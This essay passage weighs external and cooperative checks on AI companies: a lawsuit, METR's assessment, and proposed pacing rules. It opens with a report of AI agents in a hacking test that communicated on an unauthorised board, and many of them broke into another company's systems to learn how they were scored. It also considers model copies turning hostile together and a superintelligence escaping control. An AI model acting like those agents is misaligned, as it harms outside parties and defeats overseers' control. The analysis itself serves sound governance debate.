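An incident in 2026 shows how AI systems can act together. While OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, some of them broke into another company's systems. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, investigated in August 2026 and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

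Copies of one AI model might form what Lovett and Pettit call a capable team more easily than human strangers do, because each copy could use its own inclinations to predict what the others would probably do, and they can exchange messages very quickly. But about 500 of the agents on the message board stayed out of the attack, so being able to communicate did not give them all the same aim.

It is unclear whether copies of a model are many agents or one. If a single update could turn every copy hostile at once, it would be misleading to apply the Can Do test as if only one copy would change and the others would still be ready to stop it. A hospital that used one copy to control its drips and another to watch for overdoses would then have much less protection than it seemed to.

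### External checks in late 2026

Some checks on AI companies are external. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the agents' attack foreseeable (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). A court can punish a company only after something has gone wrong, but the prospect of punishment may make other companies more careful.

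Other checks depend on the companies' cooperation. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate how much faster the company's models were improving. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. That concern may have been justified, but a check is only partly external if the company being checked decides what the public can see.

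Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, outlined stricter rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). They would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside AI companies. They would also let the government block risky training, and might make a company wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to control.

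By republican standards, these rules would be an improvement, because a company could not drop them when they became inconvenient. They would also give the government more power over AI, so citizens would need to be able to check how the government used that power.

The rules would work best while AI systems are still tools companies can switch off. If Sparrow is right, no inspector could control a superintelligence once it existed, so the power to block its training would matter more than any later inspection. A 90-day wait would help only if the evaluators could understand the new model by the end of it.
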